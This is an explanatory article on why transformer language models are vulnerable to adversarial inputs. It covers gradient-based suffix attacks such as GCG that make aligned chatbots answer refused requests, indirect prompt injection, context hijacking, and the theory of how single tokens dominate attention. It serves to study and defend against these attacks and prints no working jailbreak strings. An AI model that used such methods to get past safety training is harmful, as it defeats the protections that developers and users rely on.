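# Adversarial inputs to transformer language models: why they work and how gradients find them

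## Adversarial inputs, transformers and gradients: the background

An adversarial input is designed to make a machine-learning model do something its developer does not want. For a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the input is text, and it often looks like an ordinary request followed by a few dozen stray symbols and word fragments. These additions can make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or print a sentence the attacker chose word for word. An attacker who has a copy of the model can search for them with the same calculus that developers use to train it, without relying on luck or clever wording.

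### From altered images to added words

The best-known adversarial inputs are pictures. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, yet a neural network that had labelled the original correctly got the altered one wrong. Other networks, with a different design or different training pictures, often made the same mistake. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reviewed these findings and added a method that fits on one line, the fast gradient sign method:

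$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and $J$ is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the loss. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss.

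With $\epsilon = 0.007$, this changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. After the network rescales pixel values, that is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. The paper's high error rates come from much larger changes. On handwritten digits, with pixels running from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible, but people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to such networks being nearly linear, which lets many small changes to the input add up.

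Biggio and Roli (2017) argue in *Wild Patterns* that the field is older than these results, and that the many papers dating it from them repeat a misconception. They go back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few changes to a spam email could get it past a filter and leave it readable. Spammers misspelled words that filters associate with spam and added words typical of honest mail, so adding words to a text is one of the oldest tricks in the field and predates the invisible pixel changes. Gradients were also used outside image recognition early on. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used them to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

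Work on images has nevertheless shaped the vocabulary. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. The similarity requirement fits text poorly. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, word pieces and symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a whole token, so text has no equivalent of making a pixel one shade brighter. Attackers therefore mostly give up on similarity and add tokens. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the user's request intact and appended an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens chosen by a computer search. The suffix doesn't need to make sense to a human reader, because a user attacking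 a chatbot from their own keyboard has nobody to hide the attack from.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. To show what a transformer does with a prompt, the example below uses gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, with figures from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The prompt is "Fresh grass has the colour".

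The tokenizer, a program outside the network, first cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 201,088. In the mathematical description, each token then becomes a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a one at the token's position and zeros everywhere else. The network multiplies this vector by a table of weights, and the product is the table's row for that token. This row is the token's embedding, here a vector of 2,880 numbers. In the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023), one of the researchers behind the suffix attack, notes that real software skips the one-hot vector and looks up the row directly. The one-hot vector is still useful in the theory because it represents the choice of a token as numbers, and one can take derivatives with respect to numbers.

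The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector of 2,880 numbers at each position in the prompt. The model has 36 layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice. Attention comes first: it takes in a weighted sum of information from the position itself and from earlier positions, with weights that depend on the text. A feed-forward block then works on what has gathered at that one position. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps for position $i$ and layer $l$ as

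$$x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(X_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l} + \mathrm{FFN}^l(x_i^{\mathrm{mid},l}),$$

where $X_{\le i}$ stands for the streams at all positions up to $i$.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have written so far, and that whatever a layer writes persists unless a later one cancels it. Attention is the only step that carries information from one position to another, so a stray token in the middle of a prompt can affect the answer only if attention at some later position picks it up.

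After the final layer, the network multiplies the stream at the last position (the one for "colour") by a second table of weights to get one score for each of the 201,088 tokens. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. We would expect "green" to be near the top. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a study of how a trigger phrase makes a 32-layer model change language, therefore treats the last position as the natural place to look for any computation that depends on the full input.

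The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the earlier tokens. From the second step on, the input includes the model's first token, which the network processes in the same way as the user's tokens.

### What the chat template adds and what safety training changes

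Before a chatbot receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks who wrote what. Hugging Face, whose software library many developers use to run open models, gives an example in its documentation page *Chat templates*. The system message is an instruction to answer in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template turns these messages into a single string that contains, in order, a marker for the system's turn, the instruction, a marker for the user's turn, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

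A chat is still one sequence of tokens for the model to continue. In the gpt-oss format, each message has one of five roles, and OpenAI trained the model to let system messages override developer messages, developer messages override user messages, and so on down to the output of tools. The model learned this ranking in training, and nothing in the architecture enforces it. NIST traces many weaknesses of applications built on language models to the fact that data and instructions arrive through the same channel.

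Safety training produces both the ranking and refusals. A developer first trains a base model to predict the next token on a very large body of text. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Often this is followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes highly rated answers more probable. In terms of the grass prompt, this training shifts probability at the last position, so that after a harmful request the opening words of a refusal should become likely and the opening words of a helpful answer unlikely.

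Kolter says that fine-tuning does not meaningfully erase a model's harmful knowledge but only hides it, so the right input can still draw it out. That seems fair for most subjects, but developers can also keep a model from learning harmful material in the first place, so that it has nothing to reveal. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered such material, especially hazardous biology, out of the pre-training text.

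### Gradients, and why text is harder than pixels

A gradient is a list with one entry for every number that goes into a calculation. Each entry is the rate at which the result changes as that number rises and the others stay fixed. If the entry for some pixel is −2 and the pixel brightens by 0.01, the result falls by about 0.02. Such estimates are reliable only for small changes. A single backward pass through a network, from output to input, computes all the entries.

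Developers train a model by taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and using it to update them. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. Ferrando and colleagues describe this gradient as measuring the model's sensitivity to each part of the input when it predicts a given token. If the input is an image, the attacker can simply change every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, recompute the gradient and repeat.

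Suppose an attacker may add 20 tokens to the grass prompt and wants the next word to be "blue". The attacker tries to minimize the loss $-\log p(\text{blue})$, which is zero when the model gives "blue" a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. The gradient of this loss with respect to the one-hot vector at one of the 20 positions has 201,088 entries, one for each token that could go there. Each entry predicts how the loss would change if a little of that token were mixed in. But the attacker can only swap one whole token for another, and the prediction is often wrong for a change that large.

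Adjusting the embedding continuously, instead of swapping tokens, readily lowers the loss, but the resulting vector matches no token, and Kolter reports that it is very hard to get from there back to real text. Trying every string is infeasible, because there are about $10^{106}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. Even testing every single-token swap in one string would take about four million runs of the model.

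For a while, this difficulty made models look safer than they were. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested two existing search methods that could change up to 30 tokens to make a model print a few toxic words. Against Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training, the better method succeeded in at most 8% of cases. The researchers did not take this as evidence that Vicuna was robust, because the methods also failed on test cases where brute force had shown that a working input existed. Models that accept images as well as text were easy to attack when the attacker could alter the image. Carlini and colleagues guessed that better text attacks would work equally well. The guess held up within the year, when Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps and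 then tests them on the model itself.

### What an attacker knows, changes and wants

GCG is a white-box attack, meaning it uses the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. NIST defines white-box more strictly, to include knowledge of the training data, which a gradient search doesn't need, and calls the cases in between "gray-box". Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-120b has white-box access to it, while outsiders have at most black-box access to a model behind a company's interface. Even then, as Biggio and Roli point out, attackers know what the system is for and roughly what data it must have learned from, and they can build an attack on a substitute model and try it on the real one.

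Attackers also differ in how much of the prompt they control. In a chat, the user can write anything in their own message but cannot change the system message before it or the marker that opens the assistant's turn after it. The marker's few fixed tokens make an attack harder because earlier methods assumed that the attacker controlled the text right before the model's output. Success also depends on where in the message the attack tokens go. On a chat version of LLaMA without safety training, Carlini and colleagues found that the same method succeeded 2% of the time with the tokens before the question and 61% of the time with them after it. An attacker who is not the user may instead plant text in a web page or email for an honest user's assistant to read, and then controls only that passage. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection.

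Four aims recur, and each needs its own test of success.

| Aim | Harmless stand-in | How one checks |
|---|---|---|
| A refused answer (a "jailbreak") | A bot with orders to discuss only cooking explains chess | A person or another model reads the answer |
| An exact string | The model prints "Grass is blue." | Compare the strings |
| A wrong label | A classifier files a glowing film review under complaints | Compare the labels |
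| An injected instruction | An assistant reads an email and obeys a line in it that asks for a reply in verse | See what the assistant did |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as successful, and it can vary considerably with the choice of judge. Against Vicuna, Zou and colleagues succeeded in 99 out of 100 cases when the aim was to produce an unwanted behaviour, and in 88 out of 100 when it was to produce an exact string. Carlini and colleagues used a simpler judge, which looked for the target word anywhere in the output. The success rate also depends on the number of tries allowed. Kolter opened his talk with a live attack on GPT-3.5 and warned the audience that it worked about half the time. If tries are independent, an attacker who can make six of them has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

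## How a single token can dominate attention

A stray token's attention weight limits the harm it can do, but the formula for that weight lets one token take almost all of the attention. Some theorists have proved that changing one token can move the output by any amount, while another has proved that a token's influence fades as the text gets longer. Both results hold because they make different assumptions about how large the numbers inside the model can get.

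### The softmax formula

A standard attention layer multiplies the residual stream at each position by three tables of weights, which gives three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The score of position $j$, as seen from position $i$, is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their length $d$. The softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

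$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

A layer runs many of these calculations side by side. Each is called a head and has its own tables.

Suppose 1,000 tokens each have a score of 0 and one more has a score of 10. Each of the 1,000 adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax denominator, while the high-scoring token adds $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$. That token's weight is therefore 22,026 / 23,026, or about 96%. A score of $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, would give it exactly half the weight. The table shows how the token's weight changes with its score and the length of the text.

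| Score of the one token (all others 0) | Weight against 1,000 others | Weight against 100,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 96% | 18% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 97% |

If the text becomes a hundred times longer, the token needs a score about 4.6 points higher ($\ln 100$) to keep the same share of attention. Together, $k$ tokens with score $s$ receive as much weight as one token with score $s + \ln k$. An attacker who adds 20 tokens to a 1,000-token prompt therefore needs a score of only 3.9 on each for them to take half the weight together.

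Dilution also affects ordinary models. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) trained small transformers to tell whether a string of bits begins with a 1, which depends on only one position. They explain the difficulty with a simple one-layer model in which the first bit has score $c$ and the other $n-1$ positions have score 0. The first bit is certain to determine the answer only if $c$ exceeds $\ln(n-1)$, because below that the other positions have more combined weight and can override it. Transformers trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing at length 1,000. Multiplying all scores by $\log n$ fixed the problem, because a token that scored 1 higher than the others before scaling then keeps just over half the weight at any length. The same fix would presumably keep an attacker's token from losing its weight in a long prompt.

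### Averages and outliers

A high weight matters because of what attention does with it. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, point out that the output $z$ of an attention head is the solution to a least-squares problem:

$$\min_z \sum_j a_j \lVert v_j - z \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j a_j (z - v_j) = 0$, and since the weights sum to one, $z = \sum_j a_j v_j$, which is the attention formula. Least squares is sensitive to outliers. At equal weight, a value ten times as far from $z$ adds a hundred times as much to the sum being minimized, so the solution shifts a long way toward it. For example, with equal weights, the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22, which is far from all of them. Minimizing the plain distance instead of its square gives the median, 3, and it would still be 3 if the 100 became a million. Hou and colleagues build a defence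 on penalties of this kind, which grow more slowly than the square for distant values.

Their argument takes the weights as given, though, and the weights do offer some protection. A change in one token's value changes the output by that amount times the token's weight, so an extreme value with a weight of 0.1% has only a thousandth of the effect it would have at full weight. An adversarial token has the most effect when its key matches the query and its value pushes the output in the direction the attacker wants. The formula has no step that compares such a value with the others before adding it in.

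### How sharply the output can change

The usual measure of this sensitivity is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $K$ such that changing the input by a certain amount never changes the output by more than $K$ times that amount. A model with a small constant would resist every attack that relies on small changes, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard attention has no such constant that holds for all inputs.

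The simplest case of their proof needs only one number $x_i$ at each of $N$ positions, with scores $a x_i x_j$ for some fixed $a$. If $x_i = 0$, every score seen from position $i$ is zero, all weights are $1/N$, and the output is the plain average. The rate at which this output changes with $x_i$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N) + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The variance measures how spread out the numbers are. It has no upper limit, so neither does the rate. With $a = 1$ and the three inputs 0, 10 and −10, the rate is 67. With 0, 100 and −100, it is 6,667, and raising the first input from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to almost 100, because the scores of the other two positions change from both being 0 to 10 and −10.

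This proof relies on inputs of unlimited size, and Kim and colleagues note that a limit on the inputs brings back a finite constant. Real transformers have such a limit. A normalization step rescales each vector before attention uses it, so its length cannot exceed some radius $R$ that depends on the trained weights. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out what remains of the problem. For $n$ vectors of length at most $R$, they prove that the constant of a single head is no more than

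$$\sqrt{3}\,\lVert V\rVert \left(\lVert A\rVert^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n\right)^{1/2}.$$

Here $V$ is the value table, $A$ combines the query and key tables, and double bars around a table mean the most it can stretch a vector. The bound grows with the square of $R$ and the square root of the length $n$. For models that attend only to earlier positions, as chatbots do, $4n+1$ becomes $n+1$, and the bound grows at the same rate. In their review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) compare this with a looser bound by Hu and colleagues that grows roughly with the square of the length.

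The $\sqrt{n}$ bound measures the combined change at all positions. Suppose 100 positions all give nearly all their weight to the same token, and its value moves by one unit. Each of the 100 outputs then moves by about one unit, and the combined change has length of about $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Castin and colleagues identify this case, where one token holds the attention of a fixed share of all positions, as one that reaches the $\sqrt{n}$ rate. No single output moves further in a longer text, but the same disturbance appears at more positions, and the next layer can read it from any of them.

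They also measured the constant in the older models BERT and GPT-2, on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. It grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, so it doubled when the text became sixteen times longer. On inputs built to be fragile, with one vector set apart from $n-1$ identical ones, it grew as $\sqrt{n}$. The trained version of GPT-2 sometimes exceeded that rate even on ordinary text, apparently because the size of its vectors changed with the text's length. The fragile inputs were vectors fed directly into an attention layer, and an attacker who can only type tokens may be unable to produce them.

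A 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues, which Luo and colleagues also describe, depends on how attention weight is spread across tokens at a given input. One factor in the bound comes from the softmax and reflects how sensitive attention is to small changes in the scores. It reaches its maximum of one half when two tokens share the weight equally. When one token has almost all the weight, the factor is close to zero, and small changes in the scores barely affect attention.

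### When length dilutes a token

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He assumed that all scores lie between $-A$ and $A$. The worst case is then one token at $A$ and all the others at $-A$, which gives the one token a weight of

$$\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

For fixed $A$, this shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Hahn applied the argument layer by layer and found that replacing any one symbol except the last changes the final vector at the last position by an amount that also shrinks as $1/n$. The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the text grows.

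This is the softmax example again, with a gap of $2A$ between the scores. For $A = 5$ the gap is 10, and the token can take 96% of the weight in a text of 1,001 tokens, but at most 2.2% in a text of a million. The guarantee is useful only when the text is much longer than $e^{2A}$ tokens, and figures from Castin and colleagues suggest that real texts are too short. They imply that vectors of realistic size could produce score gaps of 200 or more in trained GPT-2 and BERT. Diluting a token with that lead would take more than $10^{87}$ others. The constant in Hahn's proof also compounds from layer to layer, and with $A = 5$ and 36 layers it exceeds $10^{300}$. Hahn says that his results describe very long inputs and needn't limit practical systems. They also don't prevent one token from dominating attention in prompts of the length people actually write.

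An attacker can get around the bound even where it has force. It covers one token, so $k$ tokens can have $k$ times the effect, and a suffix that grows in proportion to the prompt keeps its influence. A small influence can also be enough to decide the answer. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that determines whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, a task where changing any bit changes the answer. It was right on all the strings they tried, up to length 1,000. Its confidence fell towards 50% as the strings got longer, as Hahn's result requires, but software that always picks the more probable answer still gives the right one, however small the margin.

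Hahn also proved a result much more favourable to attackers for hard attention, a simplified version in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. For any such transformer and any sufficiently long input, one can fix a small share of the symbols, say 1%, so that the output depends on at most a constant number of the rest, however long the input is. The proof goes layer by layer and picks symbols that reach the top score for several heads at once, so that these heads ignore nearly everything else. Hahn notes that attention in trained models often concentrates on a few positions, which makes the simplification less artificial than it sounds. The theorem doesn't provide a practical attack, because the fixed symbols may have to sit anywhere in the text and the proof gives no control over what the model then outputs.

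### Forcing a prediction with one example

In one small model, a single token gives full control over the output. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that learn a rule from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contains $M$ examples, and each example pairs a list of numbers $x_i$, the features, with a label $y_i$. A hidden rule $w$, new for every prompt, produces the labels by $y_i = w^\top x_i$. The prompt ends with a query $x_q$, whose label the model has to predict.

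Their theorem concerns a model with one layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights. One token holds a whole example, features and label together. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues had shown that training such a model, from a suitable starting point, leads to the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\, x_i^\top W x_q,$$

where $W$ is a matrix that comes out of training. This amounts to one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Each example adds its own term to the sum, and no term can reduce the weight of another.

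Now let an attacker replace the first example with $(x_{\text{adv}}, y_{\text{adv}})$ in order to get the prediction $y_{\text{bad}}$. Setting $\hat{y} = y_{\text{bad}}$ and solving for the new label gives

$$y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}} - \sum_{i=2}^{M} y_i\, x_i^\top W x_q}{x_{\text{adv}}^\top W x_q}.$$

A solution exists unless the denominator is zero, which has probability zero when the features are random. Theorem 4.1 of the paper states this for any target value and any moment during training.

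For example, suppose the features are single numbers, $W = 1$, and the rule is $y = 2x$. The prompt has 40 examples, half with $x = 1$ and $y = 2$, and half with $x = -1$ and $y = -2$. Each product $y_i x_i$ is 2, so for the query $x_q = 1$ the model correctly predicts $80/40 = 2$. To make it predict 10 by changing one example, the attacker has to raise the sum to 400. The other 39 examples contribute 78, so the changed example needs the label 322 if $x_{\text{adv}} = 1$, or 3,220 if $x_{\text{adv}} = 0.1$. With 1,000 examples in the prompt and $x_{\text{adv}} = 1$, the label would have to be 8,002.

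The attack changes only one example, but the change may have to be enormous. According to the theorem, the attacker can keep either the features or the label normal and produce the whole effect by changing the other. In the example above, an attacker who leaves the label at 2 needs a feature of 161. A simple check for implausible numbers would catch either version, and Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the lack of any such check in the model's learned method. The attacker also has to know $W$, the query and all the other examples, which makes this a white-box attack. An attacker on a chatbot has to choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can't make an embedding arbitrarily large.

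### Experiments with deeper models

The same researchers then attacked models with the GPT-2 design, which have softmax attention and several layers. The models were small, the main one having 8 layers and 6.4 million weights, and were trained only on regression problems with 20 features and up to 40 examples. No formula gives the attack here, so they found it by gradient descent on the numbers in the prompt. Changing the features of one example was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target. Changing labels worked less well and usually took several examples, unlike in the linear model. Attacks computed with the theorem's formulas made these models' predictions wrong but did not bring them to the target.

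Longer prompts weakened attacks on a fixed number of examples but had little effect on attacks on a fixed share of them, as one would expect if each example's influence shrinks roughly as $1/n$. Extra layers brought no consistent benefit.

Adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked prompts, helped considerably. Models trained against attacks on three examples also resisted attacks on seven, even though the test attacks ran for 100 gradient steps and the training attacks for only 5. Using attacked prompts from the start worked about as well as using them only in a shorter final phase. Training against changed features reduced accuracy on clean prompts by almost nothing, and training against changed labels reduced it somewhat more. The protection was strongest against the type of attack seen in training and modest against the other. Anwar and colleagues were surprised by how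 well this worked, since regression with corrupted data is a hard problem in statistics, but they warn against reading too much into results from such a simple task.

They also tested whether an attack optimized on one model works on another. Attacks transferred well between models with 3 or 6 layers that differed only in the random seed used in training, but transfer got worse as the number of layers increased. Larger models with the same design and training may learn different methods for solving the same problem, or they may learn the same method and store it differently. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

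### Repeating true statements

An attacker can also use true statements to lead a model to a wrong answer, which is called *context hijacking*. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this with GPT-2, which normally completes a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport with "tennis". Putting two copies of a true sentence in front, saying that he is not good at playing basketball, made the 12-layer version answer "basketball". It took eight copies to change the 24-layer version's answer and eleven to change the 36-layer version's. Across four types of task, deeper versions also took more copies to mislead on average.

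The larger versions of GPT-2 are also wider, so this comparison alone doesn't show that depth is the reason. Li and colleagues therefore analysed a linear transformer that sorts inputs into two classes, where the effect of depth is easier to isolate. The misleading examples lie as close as possible to the query, on the boundary between the classes, and have the opposite label from the query. The prediction then depends on whether what the model learned in training outweighs the repeated examples. A model with $L$ layers can carry out $L$ steps of gradient descent on the examples. Li and colleagues prove that a well-trained deeper model takes finer steps, which the misleading examples disturb less, and their simulations are consistent with this.

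This seems to contradict Anwar and colleagues, who saw no steady gain from depth, but the two studies allow different attacks. Li and colleagues' attacker can only repeat true statements, while Anwar and colleagues' attacker can put any numbers into the prompt and tune them against the model. Depth may well help against the first attack and do little against the second. The tasks also differ, so this is only a plausible reading.

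### Whether attention is to blame

The softmax makes it easy for one token to dominate, since the token's weight relative to the others grows exponentially with its score. But models without a softmax, and even without attention, have the same kind of weakness. The linear transformer in Theorem 4.1 has no softmax, yet one example controls it completely. Anwar and colleagues also attacked ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, and found it about as vulnerable as their transformers. GoogLeNet, the image classifier that the fast gradient sign method fooled, has no attention layers either.

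Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text token by token and updates a running summary, are in principle no better at limiting the influence of a single token. Hahn contrasts them with transformers on this point. A recurrent network that tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s will reverse its summary if a single bit changes, however long the text is. By this measure, attention with bounded scores is safer for very long inputs.

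Anwar and colleagues found some evidence that transformers are fragile in ways that least squares is not. In their regression experiments, when they changed the features, attacks on least squares carried over to transformers better than the other way around. They did not attack recurrent networks or state-space models, a newer family that also relies on a running summary. Training those on the same regression problems and attacking them in the same way would test more directly how much attention itself contributes.

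## Why a few tokens control so much output

Models without attention are fragile too, so researchers have also looked for causes other than the softmax. One explanation, from 2014, is that many small changes add up. A later one is that fragility depends on how much information an attacker controls relative to how much they want to dictate. The most recent is that fragility comes from the way networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. These explanations make different predictions about model size and training, and none of them fits all the results.

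### Small changes that add up

The simplest part of a network multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. Their best choice is to raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the sum then grows by

$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n,$$

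where $\eta$ is the list of changes and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The limit on each change stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total effect grows in proportion to $n$.

For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If every weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the attack moves the sum by 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03. A network can therefore be robust to noise and still fail against an attack.

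The attack also works on linear models. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of them wrong when attacked with $\epsilon$ set to 0.25. Deeper networks trained on noisy digits still mislabelled 86% to 90% of attacked digits. Training on attacked digits helped much more, cutting the error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that ignores small changes near its training examples, which a linear model cannot. Their argument explains why ordinary training leaves networks open to attack, but it doesn't imply that the weakness is unavoidable.

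This account only partly applies to text. Swapping one token in gpt-oss-120b replaces all 2,880 numbers in its embedding, so 20 attack tokens replace 57,600 numbers. But the attacker must choose from existing embeddings and can't set each number separately, so counting dimensions overstates how much the attacker controls.

### Counting bits

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposes that vulnerability depends on the ratio between the size of the input the attacker controls and the size of the output they want to dictate. Image classifiers are an extreme case because the input is large and the output is small. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, and the network chooses among only 10 labels. As a result, any given picture tends to be close to others that the network would assign to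 each of the other labels. With a language model, an experimenter can vary both sides of the ratio by attacking more tokens or demanding a longer output.

In the main experiments, the attacker adds arbitrary vectors to the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens and wants the model to continue with $t$ particular tokens. Each embedding has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, so the attacker controls $adp$ bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of size $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so the target contains $t \log_2 V$ bits. If it takes $\chi$ bits of input to fix one bit of output, the longest target the attacker can force satisfies

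$$\chi\, t_{\max} \log_2 V = a\,d\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_{\max} = \kappa a \quad \text{with} \quad \kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}.$$

Fort calls $\kappa$ the attack multiplier and $\chi$ the attack resistance. With $d = 512$ dimensions, $p = 16$ bits per dimension and a vocabulary of $V = 50{,}000$ tokens, one embedding holds 8,192 bits and one output token takes 15.6 bits, so $\kappa = 525/\chi$. If each input bit fixed one output bit ($\chi = 1$), a single embedding could determine 525 tokens.

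To measure $\kappa$, Fort used random tokens for both the prompt and the target and ran up to 300 steps of gradient descent. An attack counted as successful if the model's most probable continuation matched the whole target, and $t_{\max}$ was the target length at which half the attacks succeeded. As predicted, $t_{\max}$ grew in proportion to $a$.

| Model | Width $d$ | Tokens forced per embedding, $\kappa$ | Input bits per output bit, $\chi$ |
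|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories 33M | 768 | 27 | 28.9 |

Fort summarizes $\chi$ as about 16 to 25 and calls it remarkably constant. That is roughly right for Pythia, a family of open models built for research, but not for the other models. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same width, precision and vocabulary, yet their resistance differs by nearly a factor of two, so training must matter as well as dimensions. $\chi$ also includes the effect of anything the formula leaves out. For instance, Fort suspects that the models don't use all 16 bits of each number. The experiments put no limit on the size of the added vectors, so they don't show how small a successful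 change can be.

On the 70M-parameter model, Fort also tried swapping real tokens. The search went through the first tokens of a 40-token prompt in turn, trying the whole vocabulary at each position. It needed about 8 attack tokens for each token it forced, while the attack on embeddings needed 1/24 of one token's embedding. That makes token swaps about 200 times weaker. The formula predicts a factor of 525, the ratio of 8,192 bits to 15.6, which is fairly close for such a simple theory. Per bit, token swaps were more efficient, with a $\chi$ of 8.3 against 21.7. Fort finds this plausible because the model was trained on tokens, not arbitrary vectors. The search never went back to improve an earlier token, so a better search might need fewer than 8 attack tokens per forced token.

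The number of attack tokens also limits what any search can achieve. For a fixed prompt, $a$ attack tokens allow $V^a$ different inputs and therefore at most $V^a$ different outputs. To be able to force *any* string of $t$ tokens, an attacker needs at least $t$ attack tokens. A particular string can require far fewer if the model already assigns it high probability, and a jailbreak doesn't usually require a particular string.

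Fort also measured how much longer texts dilute an attack. On the same small model, the attack on embeddings kept its strength with up to 100 random tokens between it and the target, then weakened with the logarithm of the distance. At 2,000 tokens, one embedding still fixed about 8 output tokens. If its influence had shrunk as $1/n$ beyond the first 100 tokens, as in Hahn's bound, it would have fixed about one.

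### Which outputs a prompt can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) approaches this problem through control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer systems such as aircraft. It considers a model that always picks its most probable next token. An output is reachable from a given text if putting some string of at most $k$ tokens before the text makes the model print that output directly after it. These outputs form the reachable set.

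The main test was a search for prompts of up to 10 tokens on 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, with GCG used for prompts of four tokens or more. On Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, the true next token of the passage was reachable at least 97% of the time. The model often rates that token as likely even without an added prompt, which makes this result less striking. The 75 tokens the model rated most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time.

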